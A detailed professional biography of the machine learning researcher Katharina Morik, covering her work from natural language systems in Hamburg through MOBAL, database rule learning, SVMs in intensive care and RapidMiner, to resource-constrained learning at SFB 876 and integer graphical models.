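# Katharina Morik: a professional biography, from Hamburg AI research to TU Dortmund and the Lamarr Institute

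## From language systems to machine learning: Hamburg, Berlin and Sankt Augustin, 1981 to 1991

Katharina Morik (born 1956) is a German computer scientist whose field is machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn rules or patterns from data. She took her doctorate at the University of Hamburg in 1981, then worked in Berlin and later in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn. In 1991 she became the first holder of the chair of artificial intelligence at the University of Dortmund, now TU Dortmund, where she led a research centre on data analysis with limited computing resources. She was later founding director of the Lamarr Institute for machine learning and AI, and retired in 2023.

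When Morik entered AI, most researchers built a program by writing facts and if-then rules by hand and adding an inference engine, which derives new facts from the stored ones. Putting an expert's knowledge into a form that a program can reason with is called knowledge acquisition. Usually a specialist, the knowledge engineer, interviewed the expert and wrote the rules. A machine learning program learns its rules from examples instead. Computer scientist Geoffrey Webb's *Integrating machine learning with knowledge acquisition through direct interaction with domain experts* treats questioning experts and learning from data as complementary ways to acquire knowledge. Morik spent the second half of the 1980s on systems that combined the two.

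A German academic of her generation normally wrote a doctoral dissertation and then a larger second thesis, the Habilitation, to qualify for a professorship. C4 was the top professorial pay grade, and a C4 professor usually headed a chair, meaning a research group with its own staff. AI was an uncertain choice for such a career. In *Geschichten der Künstlichen Intelligenz in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, the historian Rudolf Seising (2023) describes how AI met years of rejection at West German universities before it became a subject within computer science. He identifies five fields that became more important there in the 1970s and 1980s: automated theorem proving, language processing, image processing, expert systems and the links with cognitive science. Machine learning is not among the five, and Morik herself started in language processing.

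### Hamburg: what people leave unsaid

TU Dortmund's page on Morik lists no studies before her 1981 doctorate. Walther von Hahn supervised the dissertation, which was published in 1982. Its German title translates as "Validating belief systems of artificial intelligence against the background of linguistic theories of implicit utterances". In the AI of the time, a belief system was a program that represented what a person believed and drew conclusions from it. Implicit utterances are what a speaker conveys without saying it. Someone who remarks that her brother has stopped smoking also conveys that she has a brother and that he used to smoke, and linguists had theories about which such conclusions a hearer may draw. These theories can be used to test a belief system, because a program that models a person's beliefs well should reach the conclusions the theories predict. The test comes from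 outside AI, so the program's builder can't pick the examples that favor it.

After her doctorate, Morik joined the project that built HAM-ANS, the Hamburg application-oriented natural language system. Users typed colloquial German and received typed replies in German. Hoeppner, Christaller and colleagues (1983) reported in *Beyond Domain-Independence* that the work took about 15 person-years over three years, and that the system answered in 5 to 25 seconds on an otherwise idle PDP-10 mainframe. They wanted one core program that could serve as the front end to very different systems, so they attached it to three from the outset: a hotel reservation system, a system that analysed images of a street intersection, and a database of fishery research from the South Atlantic and the Indian Ocean.

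The core translated each sentence twice. The parser first turned it into a formal language called SURF, which stayed close to the German wording and left the scope of words like "every" unresolved. A second step translated the result into a language called DEEP, which resolved such ambiguities. The program could then evaluate the DEEP expression against its stored information about the hotel or the intersection. Answers went through the same steps in reverse.

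Morik is one of seven authors of the paper, which does not identify their individual contributions. The hotel application is the one closest to her dissertation and to her next work. The program played a hotel manager trying to let a particular room. Callers seldom list their wishes, so the program had to infer them from indirect remarks, and an explicit model of the caller was one of the main research topics. In a sample dialogue, the caller asks whether the room has a television or a radio and learns that it has only a radio. He sounds doubtful when told that the room is well lit, and the program adds that it has a big window. The program could also slant its descriptions in the room's favour. The underlying expert system existed only in rudimentary form, so the dialogue is better evidence of how the program handled language than of how well it could book rooms.

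Morik also studied what customers wanted from natural language systems. She presented this work at the main international AI conference of 1983 as *Demand and Requirements for Natural Language Systems* and published a journal version, *Customers' Requirements for Natural Language Systems*, in 1984.

Guessing a caller's wishes became a subject of its own in *The Real Estate Agent* (Morik and Rollinger, 1985), a paper about a program that plays an estate agent. It built on the work of the American computer scientist Elaine Rich, who used stereotypes, or bundles of traits that tend to occur together. One remark from the user activates a stereotype, and the program provisionally assumes the remaining traits. The result is a user model, the program's record of what its user wants, knows or believes. Morik and Rollinger wanted more flexible profiles than Rich's, and a way to count arguments against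 an assumption as well as for it.

For this they replaced truth values with what they called a two-dimensional evidence space, in which each proposition gets one value for the evidence in its favour and another for the evidence against it. In an invented example, a customer mentions two small children. The stereotype of a young family suggests that he wants a quiet street, so the proposition "wants a quiet street" moves from (0, 0), no evidence, to perhaps (0.7, 0). Then he says that he goes out most evenings and would like bars within walking distance, and the proposition moves to (0.7, 0.6). On a single scale from false to true, the two remarks would largely cancel, leaving the value near the middle, about where it would be if the customer had said nothing. Using two values separates a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence. In the first case an agent should find out more, and in the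 second the agent should ask the customer which wish comes first.

### Berlin: a theory before the rules

In 1985, at the Technical University of Berlin, Morik took over the internal management of a joint project called LERNER (German for "learner"). According to her own chair's page at TU Dortmund, the project produced the first German knowledge acquisition system to integrate machine learning. In her 1987 paper *Acquiring domain models*, Morik distinguished this system, BLIP, from the learning apprentice systems of the day, which start with a theory of their domain and use it to produce and refine the shallow rules of a working program. BLIP was for the stage before that, when nobody has yet written down which kinds of object the domain contains, which relations hold between them, and which concepts the rules will need.

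People make mistakes at that stage, and Morik planned for them with an approach she called sloppy modeling. The user starts with a rough model, the system does part of the work of extending it, and either can revise any earlier decision. TU Dortmund's page describes the aim as a system that acts as an assistant to the knowledge engineer. Webb's own system, the Knowledge Factory, went further in one respect by letting the expert work directly with the learning program, without a knowledge engineer.

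Sloppy modeling differs from both the classic interview and automatic learning. In the interview, an expert dictates finished rules and an engineer types them in. This depends on the expert already having the right concepts and being able to state them, and when a rule turns out to be wrong, the engineer often has only a text editor to fix it. In *Balanced Cooperative Modeling*, Morik (1993) calls the fully automatic case one-shot learning. The user prepares examples and background knowledge, runs an algorithm such as ID3, which learns decision trees, and accepts the result. If new counterexamples turn up, the user assembles a new set of examples and runs the algorithm again. In interactive learning, the program directs the process and prompts the user for the information it needs. Morik proposed balanced cooperation, in which users can supply any kind of knowledge at any time or leave it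 to a learning tool, and have to answer prompts only if they have asked for them.

She completed her Habilitation in Berlin in 1988.

### Sankt Augustin: MOBAL

Morik then moved to the GMD, Germany's national research centre for computer science, in Sankt Augustin. There she worked on the Machine Learning Toolbox, which the European Community funded under its ESPRIT research programme. She developed MOBAL, the successor to BLIP, with Jörg-Uwe Kietz, Volker Klingspor, Edgar Sommer and Stefan Wrobel. *Balanced Cooperative Modeling* describes the system.

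Her running example in that article is traffic law. The session below combines her fragments and adds a few facts to fill the gaps.

The user enters the facts he knows, for example that Luc owns a certain Renault, that the Renault was involved in a parking offence, and that Luc is responsible for the offence. MOBAL stores the first of these as owner(luc, renault2). The user need not declare in advance what kinds of object exist, because one of the tools groups names into sorts according to the positions in which they occur, such as things that own and things that are owned. MOBAL treats whatever the user leaves out as unknown. Many logic-based programs instead make the closed-world assumption, which treats anything unstated as false. Morik rejected this assumption because it requires the user to know from the start which statements would complete an example.

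Then MOBAL looks for rules. The rule discovery tool, RDT, works from the facts and from rule models, which are skeletons of rules with blanks where the predicates should go:

R1(X, Y) & R2(Z, Y) → Q(X, Z)

RDT fills the blanks systematically and tests each result against the facts. It tries the most general skeletons first and moves to a more specific one only if a rule fails the user's acceptance criterion while enough facts still match it. With "owner", "involved" and "responsible" in the blanks it arrives at

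owner(X, Y) & involved(Z, Y) → responsible(X, Z)

or, in words, whoever owns a vehicle that was involved in an event is responsible for that event. The sorts keep RDT from trying nonsensical combinations. So does the topology, a map of which groups of predicates may serve as conditions for which others. It excludes, for instance, a rule that would judge an owner's parking from his insurance contract. Researchers call this kind of learning, in which examples, background knowledge and results are all statements in logic, inductive logic programming (ILP).

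The new rule is too broad. The user adds that Luc's Renault was also involved in event3, and the inference engine derives that Luc is responsible for event3. If event3 was a serious offence and someone else was driving, the user can enter the negation, not(responsible(luc, event3)), which gives the statement the truth value "contradictory". In standard logic, a single contradiction makes every statement provable, but MOBAL's inference engine excludes the contradictory part and continues with the rest. A revision tool displays the chain of inferences that led to the contradiction, so that the user or the system can decide which step is wrong. In normal use, MOBAL also has the values "true", "false" and "unknown", and the four values match the corners of the evidence space in the estate agent paper.

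The smallest repair to a rule is to add an exception. Every rule in MOBAL has a support set, which states the objects it applies to, and the combination (luc, renault2, event3) can be excluded from that set. Morik traces the idea of support sets to a 1983 paper by Werner Emde, Christopher Habel and Claus-Rainer Rollinger, her co-author on the estate agent. If event12 and event13 also turn out to be exceptions, and the total exceeds the user's threshold, the revision tool calls CLT, a tool that learns concepts. CLT treats the cases where the rule worked as positive examples and the exceptions as negative ones, and searches for a definition that separates them. In the traffic example the missing concept is "minor violation", and the revised rule holds only for minor violations. Morik explains in a note that in Germany the owner pays the fine for a minor violation even if he was not driving.

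So the user began with a wrong rule and ended with a better one and a concept missing from the first model. But CLT can build such a concept only from predicates already in the knowledge base. If nothing there distinguishes a parking ticket from a serious offence, a person has to supply the distinction.

The cooperation is balanced because the user could have done any of these steps by hand. Each kind of knowledge in MOBAL also has a tool that can produce it.

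| What the user can enter | What can produce it instead |
|---|---|
| Facts | The inference engine, from rules and other facts |
| Rules | RDT, from facts and rule models |
| Rule models | A tool that blanks out the predicates in existing rules |
| Sorts | A tool that groups the names occurring in facts |
| Topology | A tool that condenses the existing rules into a graph |
| Definitions of concepts | CLT, from positive and negative examples |

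This arrangement needs a single notation that suits the user and every tool. MOBAL's designers insisted on one, a restricted higher-order logic that Wrobel had proved tractable, although Hoeppner and colleagues in Hamburg had concluded that HAM-ANS contained too many kinds of process for a uniform representation. With the shared notation, RDT could use the rules it had learned as background knowledge for learning more. The Machine Learning Toolbox as a whole instead connected several learning systems that each kept its own format.

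Ryszard Michalski, who edited the special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* in which the article appeared, summed it up as cooperation among learning mechanisms, with the user as one of them. Morik put the user above the other mechanisms and held that the user should guide the learning and stay in control of the modeling.

Morik acknowledges several difficulties with MOBAL. New users missed the strict guidance of an interactive system and had trouble choosing among the options. Setting the acceptance criteria took experience. People who knew programs like ID3 tended not to enter relations and did by hand what MOBAL could have learned, while those with less computing background made better use of it. RDT cannot find a rule if the rule model for it is missing. When the user withdraws a fact, MOBAL deletes everything it has derived from that fact, but it does not keep track of which rules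 it learned from it. Morik also writes that RDT is much faster than FOIL, a rival rule learner, when the rule models suit the task, but she gives no timings.

The article lists four applications, which support the design only in part. The team itself created the traffic-law knowledge base, which grew in automatic mode. For icterus (jaundice), a physician supplied facts and rules, but the team built the model by hand and used the tools only to inspect it. The tools helped with inspection by condensing the graph of about 200 rules from 127 nodes to a topology of 50. In the third application, on undescended testicles, the team again entered the diagnosis model by hand, with a medical expert. The fourth application, on security policies in distributed systems, best supports the whole cycle. It used knowledge from the French company Alcatel-Alsthom, and CLT formed a new concept that refined a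 rule, as in the traffic example, but on a problem from outside the team. None of the four applications includes a comparison of MOBAL with a knowledge engineer working alone or with a one-shot learner on the same task.

Morik submitted the article in September 1991, the year she accepted the C4 professorship in Dortmund. Academic Press published the book-length account of this line of work, *Knowledge Acquisition and Machine Learning*, in 1993. She wrote it with Kietz, Emde and her doctoral student Wrobel.

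## The Dortmund chair: research, doctoral students and conferences

Morik made machine learning the main subject of the chair she set up in Dortmund in 1991. The Lamarr Institute's *Prof. Dr. Katharina Morik* traces her methods from ILP through support vector machines (SVMs) to probabilistic graphical models, which describe the dependencies among many uncertain quantities. In its first two decades, the chair applied such methods to mobile robots, car warranties, retail sales, intensive care, insurance and music.

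### The representation race

A learning algorithm needs examples in a fixed format, which someone has to design. In *The Representation Race*, Morik (2000) called designing the input and output formats the hardest task in applying machine learning. In the accompanying slides, she added that practiced users get good results from any learning system, whatever the application, because they prepare their data well.

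Her main example was time. An intensive care unit records vital signs every minute. Counting the minutes from midnight can reveal that doctors adjust treatments on the morning round, even when the patient is no worse than at 2 a.m. Counting from the start of monitoring can reveal patterns tied to the length of the stay. Sometimes only the order of events matters, as when one sweetens tea by adding sugar and then stirring until it dissolves. Duration matters too when the tea has to steep for three minutes. Morik also borrowed a distinction from the theory of grammar between the order of events and their grouping into larger units, as "add sugar" and "stir" together make up "sweeten".

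In a retail project, the team had to predict sales 4 to 13 weeks ahead from 104 weeks of data on 50 items in 20 shops. An SVM needs rows of numbers of a fixed length, so the team cut each sales history into overlapping windows. With a window of three weeks and a horizon of four, the first row contains the sales of weeks 1 to 3 and a marker for the season, and the SVM has to predict the sales of week 7. The next row starts at week 2. The team first tried adding the shops together, which worked badly, and then trained a separate model for each item in each shop, 1,000 in all. Morik gives no error figures for either approach.

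She does give figures for a robot with 24 distance sensors. A program first divided each sensor's readings into intervals, starting a new one whenever the slope changed by more than a threshold, and gave each interval a label such as "increase", "decrease" or "peak". An ILP program then learned which sequences of labels occur as the robot moves along a wall or through a door. Further rounds combined neighboring sensors, and finally all the sensors with the robot's actions. Accuracy rose from 74.7% at the lowest level to 93.8% at the highest for doors, and from 27.1% to 54.3% for walls. This surprised Morik, because each level learned from the output of the less accurate rules below it.

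### Learning rules inside a database

RDT, the rule discovery tool in MOBAL, required facts in logical notation, but companies stored their data in relational databases. Researchers in inductive logic programming (ILP) usually copied a small sample into their own format. Faster programs such as Apriori could process a whole database, but they found only which attributes tend to occur together and could not express a condition like "the value of A is at most the value of B".

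In *A Multistrategy Approach to Relational Knowledge Discovery in Databases*, Morik and Brockhausen (1996) aimed to learn logical rules from the full data. They described their program, RDT/DB, as the first ILP rule learner to work directly with a database management system. A later version of the paper appeared under the same title in the journal *Machine Learning* (Morik and Brockhausen, 1997).

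RDT/DB reads the names of tables and columns from the database's own catalog and leaves the data where they are. Like RDT, it fills the blanks in rule skeletons. One result is

region(X1, europe) & licensed(Y, X1) & produced(Y, X2) → region(X2, europe)

which means that cars licensed in Europe were also produced there. To test the rule, the program writes two queries in SQL, the standard database language. One counts the cases that fit the whole rule, and the other counts those that meet the conditions but contradict the conclusion.

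The sample tables in the 1996 paper contain two cars. The one from Stuttgart is licensed in Ulm, which supports the rule, and the one from Kyoto is licensed in Stuttgart, which contradicts it. A typical acceptance criterion subtracts the number of contradicting cases from the number of supporting ones and divides the result by the number of cases in which the conclusion holds. The tables list two European places, so the score is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and any positive threshold would reject the rule.

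With r skeletons, p predicates and at most k slots per skeleton, there are at most r × pᵏ candidate rules, however many rows the database has, as long as the program does not also have to find specific values. Each candidate requires two queries. Daimler-Benz, which partly funded the work, supplied a 2.6-gigabyte database on all vehicles of one Mercedes type, with 40 tables of about 40 columns each. If each column becomes a predicate, p is about 1,600, and one skeleton with three slots allows about four billion candidates. With 40 columns, it allows 64,000. Making each table a single predicate would also keep p small, but the program would then have to try combinations of values for all the columns.

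Three simpler learning programs therefore reduced the search first:

- FDD looked for columns that determine other columns, and used the result to rank columns from general to specific. RDT/DB tried the general ones first and stopped when it found acceptable rules.
- NUM_INT sorted the numbers in a column and split them at the largest gaps, so that a rule could refer to a range of costs. It took 35 minutes on about 750,000 rows, 25 of them spent waiting for the database.
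- STT grouped vehicle parts using facts from a mechanics' workbook, such as their function, their position and the ways they can fail. This took about eight hours, but only once. Four of the resulting groups replaced a column with almost 10,000 different values.

Without this preparation, RDT/DB found rules that were about 100% correct but uninteresting, for example that a certain engine variant belongs to a certain engine type, which every mechanic knew. With the cost ranges from NUM_INT, it found 23 rules with accuracies of 79% to 84%. Morik and Brockhausen could not publish examples of the more interesting rules because the data were confidential, and they had not yet systematically compared the combinations of programs. The experiment showed that relational learning could run on a large industrial database, but outsiders could not judge how useful the rules were to Daimler-Benz.

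### Support vector machines in intensive care

Morik, Brockhausen and Joachims (1999), in *Combining statistical learning with a knowledge-based approach*, used numerical learning and logic for different parts of one problem. They wanted a system that would recommend changes to the drugs that support a patient's circulation. A hospital in Salt Lake City had built a comparable system for breathing support, and writing its rules had taken about 25 person-years. The researchers wanted to find out whether machine learning could do as well with less work.

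The data came from a 16-bed surgical intensive care unit at Dortmund's city hospital and covered 147 patients between January 1997 and October 1998. They included 679,817 observations at one-minute intervals, with 118 attributes. Many values were missing, and the times of nurses' entries differed from those of a drug's measured effect by about 12 minutes on average. The records did not include the reason a patient needed intensive care.

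The team used SVMs, which can handle many numerical attributes at once, to choose drug changes, and medical rules in MOBAL to check those choices. An SVM separates two classes with the boundary that lies farthest from the nearest examples on either side. The first task was to predict whether a doctor who changed a dose had raised or lowered it. The best representation used 18 attributes from a single minute before the change. Including up to an hour of the patient's history brought no significant improvement, which doctors found plausible, since they mostly decide on the readings they see when they enter the room. Accuracy ranged from 81.3% for adrenaline to 86.9% for nifedipine. On 40 cases involving dobutamine, a heart drug, the SVM matched the original decision 34 times, and a doctor given the same information matched it 32 times.

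The second task added the option of leaving the dose alone. For each drug, one SVM separated "raise" from everything else and another separated "lower" from everything else. Increases and decreases are rare, so an SVM that treats all errors alike can do well by almost never recommending one. The team therefore gave the two classes different error costs, C₊ for positive examples and C₋ for negative ones, and minimized

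½‖w‖² + C₊ × (errors on positive examples) + C₋ × (errors on negative examples)

where w fixes the direction of the boundary and a small ‖w‖ means a wide margin. They set the costs by the rule

C₊ / C₋ = number of negative examples / number of positive examples

Suppose that 10 of 100 training cases are increases (positives) and the other 90 are negatives. The ratio of negatives to positives is 9, so a missed increase carries the same penalty as nine false alarms. The total penalty is therefore 90 for misclassifying either every positive (10 × 9) or every negative (90 × 1). The table compares two boundaries, ignoring the margin and counting each error as 1, although a real SVM penalizes examples more the farther they are on the wrong side.

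| Boundary | Missed increases | False alarms | Cost with equal weights | Cost with the 9:1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 8 | 56 |
| B | 2 | 12 | 14 | 30 |

Equal weights favor A, but the rule favors B. Morik and colleagues chose the ratio because they had no data for a better cost model, and it does not measure how much either error harms a patient. Cost weighting also does not always work. Brank, Grobelnik and colleagues (2003), in *Training text classifiers with SVM on very few positive examples*, found it ineffective for text. Their boundaries had a reasonable direction but were in the wrong place, so the classifier accepted too few cases. Akbani, Kwek and Japkowicz (2004), in *Applying Support Vector Machines to Imbalanced Datasets*, also described the success of SVMs as very limited when negative examples heavily outnumber positive ones. The hospital data were less imbalanced,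 as doctors had raised the adrenaline dose in 48 of the 473 test cases.

With the weighting, the SVMs matched the doctors' decisions in 299 of 473 cases for dobutamine (63%) and 374 for adrenaline (79%). Always choosing "no change" would have matched 259 and 366. Overall accuracy for adrenaline was therefore barely above this baseline, although the SVMs identified 23 of the 48 increases and 41 of the 59 decreases, and recommended the opposite of the doctor's decision only seven times.

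A doctor also judged 95 of the cases from the same information. The SVMs matched the original decision in 58 cases for dobutamine and 77 for adrenaline, while the doctor matched it in 52 and 76. Morik and colleagues called the SVMs' performance comparable to an expert's. But always choosing "no change" would have matched 54 and 76, so the test is a poor measure of skill. A decision that differs from the original doctor's is also not necessarily a mistake.

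For this reason the team also compared the consequences of the decisions. Michael Imhoff, who led the hospital's intensive care section, supplied the medical knowledge for 39 rules and 88 facts about the effects of drugs, for example that dobutamine raises the heart rate. MOBAL applied them to the SVM's recommendation and to the doctor's decision. For dobutamine, the rules predicted the same effects for both in 383 of 473 cases, while the decisions themselves were identical in 299.

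How much this helps depends on the rules, which the team checked against 8,200 past interventions. From these, MOBAL derived 22,599 expected effects. The vital sign stayed stable in 13,364 cases, moved as predicted in 5,165, and moved the other way in 4,070. The paper counts stable cases as agreement, since good treatment keeps a patient stable, and reports that 83.56% of predictions were correct, although its own counts give 81.99%. Among the 9,235 cases in which the vital sign changed, the rules predicted the direction correctly 56% of the time.

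The team then used ILP to look for what set the contradictions apart, and tested 121 hypotheses without finding a clear answer. The records lacked the necessary information. Imhoff suggested irregular heartbeats, which the data did not include, and the heart's output, which the unit seldom measured because measuring it carries a risk. MOBAL also lacked the information it needed in the traffic-law example.

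All these tests used old records, which cannot show how a patient would have fared under a different treatment. A review by a committee of medical experts was still to come.

### MiningMart, SVMlight and RapidMiner

In each of these projects, most of the skill went into preparing the data, and other users could not easily reuse that work. MiningMart, a European project that Morik coordinated, was meant to make it reusable. Earlier projects had tried, with little success, to build tools that recommend a learning method for a given dataset. Trying every possible sequence of preparation steps would take too much computing. Morik instead proposed storing sequences that had already worked.

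A stored case in MiningMart contains the chain of steps from the raw tables to the result, and describes the data and each step in business terms. In the retail example, the chain would select a shop and an item, cut the sales history into windows, add the season and train the SVM. Another retailer could link the descriptions to its own tables, and the system would generate the SQL to run the steps there. The 2000 paper describes this plan just after the start of the project, and has no results showing that people who hadn't built a case could reuse it with less effort than starting over.

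Younger researchers wrote the chair's best-known programs. Thorsten Joachims wrote SVMlight, the SVM program used in the intensive care study, and extended it to weight some types of error more heavily than others. The obvious way to train an SVM requires a table comparing every example with every other, which has 100 million entries for 10,000 examples. SVMlight works on a small set of examples at a time, keeps the rest fixed, and repeats this until the solution stops improving. The library catalog EconBiz dates Joachims's paper on the method, *Making large-scale SVM learning practical*, to 1998.

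SVMlight was one of the first efficient SVM programs, and researchers could download and use it for free. ML2R's *Introducing the Leadership Team* overstates this by saying that Morik's department developed the "first efficient implementation" of the SVM. In 1997 Edgar Osuna, Robert Freund and Federico Girosi at MIT had already split the problem into smaller pieces and trained an SVM on 50,000 examples to detect faces. Joachims built on their approach. In 1998 John Platt of Microsoft Research published another fast method, sequential minimal optimization, which changes only two examples' weights at a time.

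Ralf Klinkenberg, Ingo Mierswa and Simon Fischer began developing RapidMiner at the chair in 2001 under the name YALE, short for "Yet Another Learning Environment". Users assemble an analysis from ready-made steps for loading, transforming, learning and testing, so that preparation and learning form one process, much as in a MiningMart case. Mierswa and Klinkenberg later founded Rapid-I, a company based on the program and later renamed RapidMiner, and Morik joined its scientific advisory board. She and Mierswa also worked on programs that find a suitable data representation themselves. In their 2005 papers on audio data, they used evolutionary search, which varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones, to assemble the steps that turn a recording into features for a classifier.

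### Doctoral students and colleagues

Stefan Wrobel, one of Morik's doctoral students, took his doctorate at Dortmund. He studied how a system can form new concepts while it revises its knowledge, and his book on the subject, *Concept Formation and Knowledge Revision*, appeared in 1994. The intensive care team used his methods in its first attempt to explain the contradictions. Wrobel became a professor in Magdeburg and in 2002 moved to his current post at the Fraunhofer institute IAIS in Sankt Augustin.

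For several others, the Dortmund doctorate and the work with Morik are clear, but the biographies and reference lists that mention their theses do not name a supervisor:

| Name | Dortmund doctorate | Subject | Work with Morik and later career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volker Klingspor | 1998 | Robot planning with learned concepts | Robot research; wrote an introductory computer science textbook with her in 2005 |
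| Anke Rieger | 1998 | Efficient reasoning about time in logic programs | Robot research |
| Thorsten Joachims | 2001 | Classifying text with SVMs | Intensive care study; later professor at Cornell University |
| Stefan Rüping | 2006 | Learning interpretable models | Research assistant at the chair; later head of a department at Fraunhofer IAIS |

Nico Piatkowski published with Morik from 2010, won TU Dortmund's dissertation prize in 2018 and later coordinated research on quantum computers at ML2R, the competence center Morik co-led. TU Dortmund's publication list also shows long collaborations with Mierswa, with Sibylle Hess on finding patterns in tables of yes-or-no data, and with Sebastian Buschjäger on learning methods for small devices. The joint papers do not establish who supervised whom.

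ML2R lists Helena Kotthaus as a senior researcher in Morik's group, with a 2018 Dortmund doctorate on the efficient use of computing resources by learning algorithms. But she had also worked in the university's Embedded Systems Group, so her later membership of Morik's chair does not show that Morik supervised the thesis.

### Conferences and learned societies

Machine learning had few meetings of its own in Europe when Morik entered the field. In 1987 she ran the German AI workshop and an international workshop on how learning programs represent knowledge. In 1989 she organized the fourth European Working Session on Learning, a series that began in 1986. She and the French computer scientist Yves Kodratoff also organized the first European summer school on machine learning.

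The working sessions became the European Conference on Machine Learning in 1993. From 2001 it met jointly with a younger conference on knowledge discovery in databases, and the joint meeting is now called ECML PKDD. Morik co-chaired the program of the 2008 meeting in Antwerp with Walter Daelemans and Bart Goethals.

Morik founded the machine learning section of the German Informatics Society in 1988 and was its spokesperson until 1993. Wrobel later became spokesperson of the society's group for knowledge discovery, data mining and machine learning.

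According to her page at TU Dortmund, Morik founded the IEEE International Conference on Data Mining with the computer scientist Xindong Wu, while ML2R and the Lamarr Institute call her a founding member. She chaired the conference's program committee in 2004. She also headed the education committees of two European research networks, one for machine learning and one for knowledge discovery. In 2006 and 2008 she organized summer schools on "ubiquitous knowledge discovery", the analysis of data from mobile and networked devices.

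## SFB 876 and machine learning with limited resources

In 2011 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the main public funder of university research in Germany, began funding SFB 876, "Providing Information by Resource-Constrained Data Analysis", a research center in Dortmund. Morik initiated the center and led it until it closed at the end of 2022. SFB stands for Sonderforschungsbereich, or Collaborative Research Center (CRC), a format the DFG uses for programs too large for one research group. The DFG funds a set of linked projects for up to 12 years, in periods of about four years, and outside reviewers assess the center before each renewal. SFB 876 ran for the full 12 years, though it had funding only until 2018 when Morik presented it in her 2017 talk *Machine Learning under Resource Constraints*.

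SFB 876 combined machine learning with embedded systems, the small computers built into sensors, cars and machines. According to its website, learning methods can improve embedded systems, and specialized hardware can run learning methods. Morik's deputy was Peter Marwedel, a Dortmund professor who worked on energy-efficient software for such systems. The DFG lists three groups of projects. Group B dealt with small and mobile devices, including a portable virus scanner, and group C with very large data sets, such as those from particle physics. Group A developed methods for both.

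Sources differ on the number of projects. Morik's 2017 slides list 13, with 20 professors and 50 doctoral students. TU Dortmund University's *Groundbreaking CRC Ends after Twelve Successful Years* gives 14, and the biographical note in Morik and Marwedel (2023), *Machine Learning under Resource Constraints*, gives 12. The counts may refer to different funding periods. Morik compared managing the center to herding cats. Over 80 researchers completed doctorates in its graduate school, which was headed by the physicist Wolfgang Rhode.

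Morik and Marwedel's book is the first of three open-access volumes that form the center's final report, with Morik as editor in chief. It covers the fundamentals, and the other two cover physics and further applications. The publisher describes the first volume as laying the foundations of a "new field", and TU Dortmund University calls the center a pioneer that involved embedded systems in machine learning research for the first time. Parts of the idea are older, however, and Piatkowski's *Exponential Families on Resource-Constrained Systems* (2018) cites work from 1994 on neural networks with simplified arithmetic and similar work from 2012 on another kind of classifier. In the university's article, Morik says that every embedded systems conference now includes machine learning, and that machine learning researchers increasingly consider hardware and resource use. Many groups outside Dortmund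 contributed to that change.

### Three ways to be cheap

Morik and Marwedel define resource constraints as the relation between the runtime, memory, communication and energy that data processing requires and what the hardware can supply. By this definition, a data center can be as constrained as a sensor if it has enough data to process. In her talk, Morik describes a small device, a Texas Instruments microcontroller with a 16-bit processor running at 16 MHz and 64 kilobytes of memory. It draws about 0.005 watts and has no floating-point unit, the part of a processor that handles fractional numbers.

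A learning method can be cheap to train, cheap to use on a device, or low in total energy, and these can conflict. If a model makes n predictions over its lifetime, then

total energy = training energy + n × energy per prediction

In *The Care Label Concept*, Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues (2021) measured the energy use of neural networks that classify photographs. They estimated the training energy by measuring ten passes through the data and scaling up to the full number. The table shows three of their four networks, with the energy per prediction on an ordinary workstation processor.

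| | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs classified correctly | 56.5% | 69.8% | 74.0% |
| Parameters (millions) | 61.1 | 11.7 | 5.5 |
| Operations per prediction (billions) | 1.43 | 3.64 | 0.45 |
| Training energy (kWh) | 2.47 | 6.55 | 35.13 |
| Energy per prediction (joules) | 0.51 | 1.50 | 1.20 |

MobileNetV3, which is designed for phones, has less than half as many parameters as ResNet-18, but training it took more than five times the energy because it needed 600 passes through the data instead of 90. It uses 0.3 joules less per prediction than ResNet-18, so it makes up for the extra 28.58 kWh of training after about 343 million predictions. A popular phone app could reach this number, but a laboratory that classifies a few thousand images would use less energy overall with ResNet-18. The break-even point could be quite different on a phone's processor.

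Model size is also a poor guide to energy use. MobileNetV3 needs an eighth as many operations as ResNet-18 but uses only a fifth less energy per prediction. AlexNet has eleven times as many parameters as MobileNetV3 but uses less than half the energy. The paper's text mistakenly describes MobileNetV3 as using more energy than ResNet-18 in operation, while its measurements show the opposite.

### Graphical models with whole numbers

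One of the center's main results was a kind of model that runs on processors without a floating-point unit. *The Integer Approximation of Undirected Graphical Models* (Piatkowski, Lee and Morik, 2014) introduced it, and *Integer undirected graphical models for resource-constrained systems* (Piatkowski, Lee and Morik, 2016) is the journal version.

The starting point is the Markov random field, a graph whose nodes are uncertain quantities and whose edges link those that depend on each other directly. The model has a weight for each state of a node and for each combination of states along an edge. To find the probability of a complete state x, one adds the weights that apply to it:

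p(x) = e^(sum of weights) / Z

where Z is the total of e^(sum of weights) over all possible states, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Powers of e are fractional numbers and slow to compute. Piatkowski and colleagues replaced e with 2 and allowed only the whole numbers from 0 to some limit K as weights. A computer finds a whole power of 2 by shifting a single bit to the left, so 2³ is a 1 shifted three places, or 1000 in binary.

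Morik's talk illustrates such models with the apps on a phone. Take a rain forecast and a map, with invented weights:

| Rain app | Map app | Weight | 2^weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 3 | 8 | 8/16 |
| on | off | 1 | 2 | 2/16 |
| off | on | 1 | 2 | 2/16 |
| on | on | 2 | 4 | 4/16 |

Replacing e with 2 does not reduce accuracy, because 2^w equals e^(w × ln 2) and rescaling the weights compensates for the change. Restricting the weights to whole numbers does reduce accuracy somewhat, because one complete state can then be twice or four times as likely as another but never three times.

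Undirected models suit this treatment because their weights can be any numbers. In a Bayesian network, which has directed edges, the parameters are probabilities and have to add up to 1. *Parameter Learning of Bayesian Network Classifiers* makes this point in favor of the integer models, but adds that some fields, such as medical expert systems, may need directed ones.

The calculations that use these whole-number weights must also avoid fractions. The standard method for finding probabilities in a large graph is belief propagation. Each node sends its neighbor a message with one number for each state the neighbor can be in. To compute the message, the node multiplies the messages it has received and adds up the results over its own states. These products soon exceed the largest number the processor can hold. Ordinary programs prevent this by dividing each number in a message by the message's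 total, but whole-number division would round the results down to 0.

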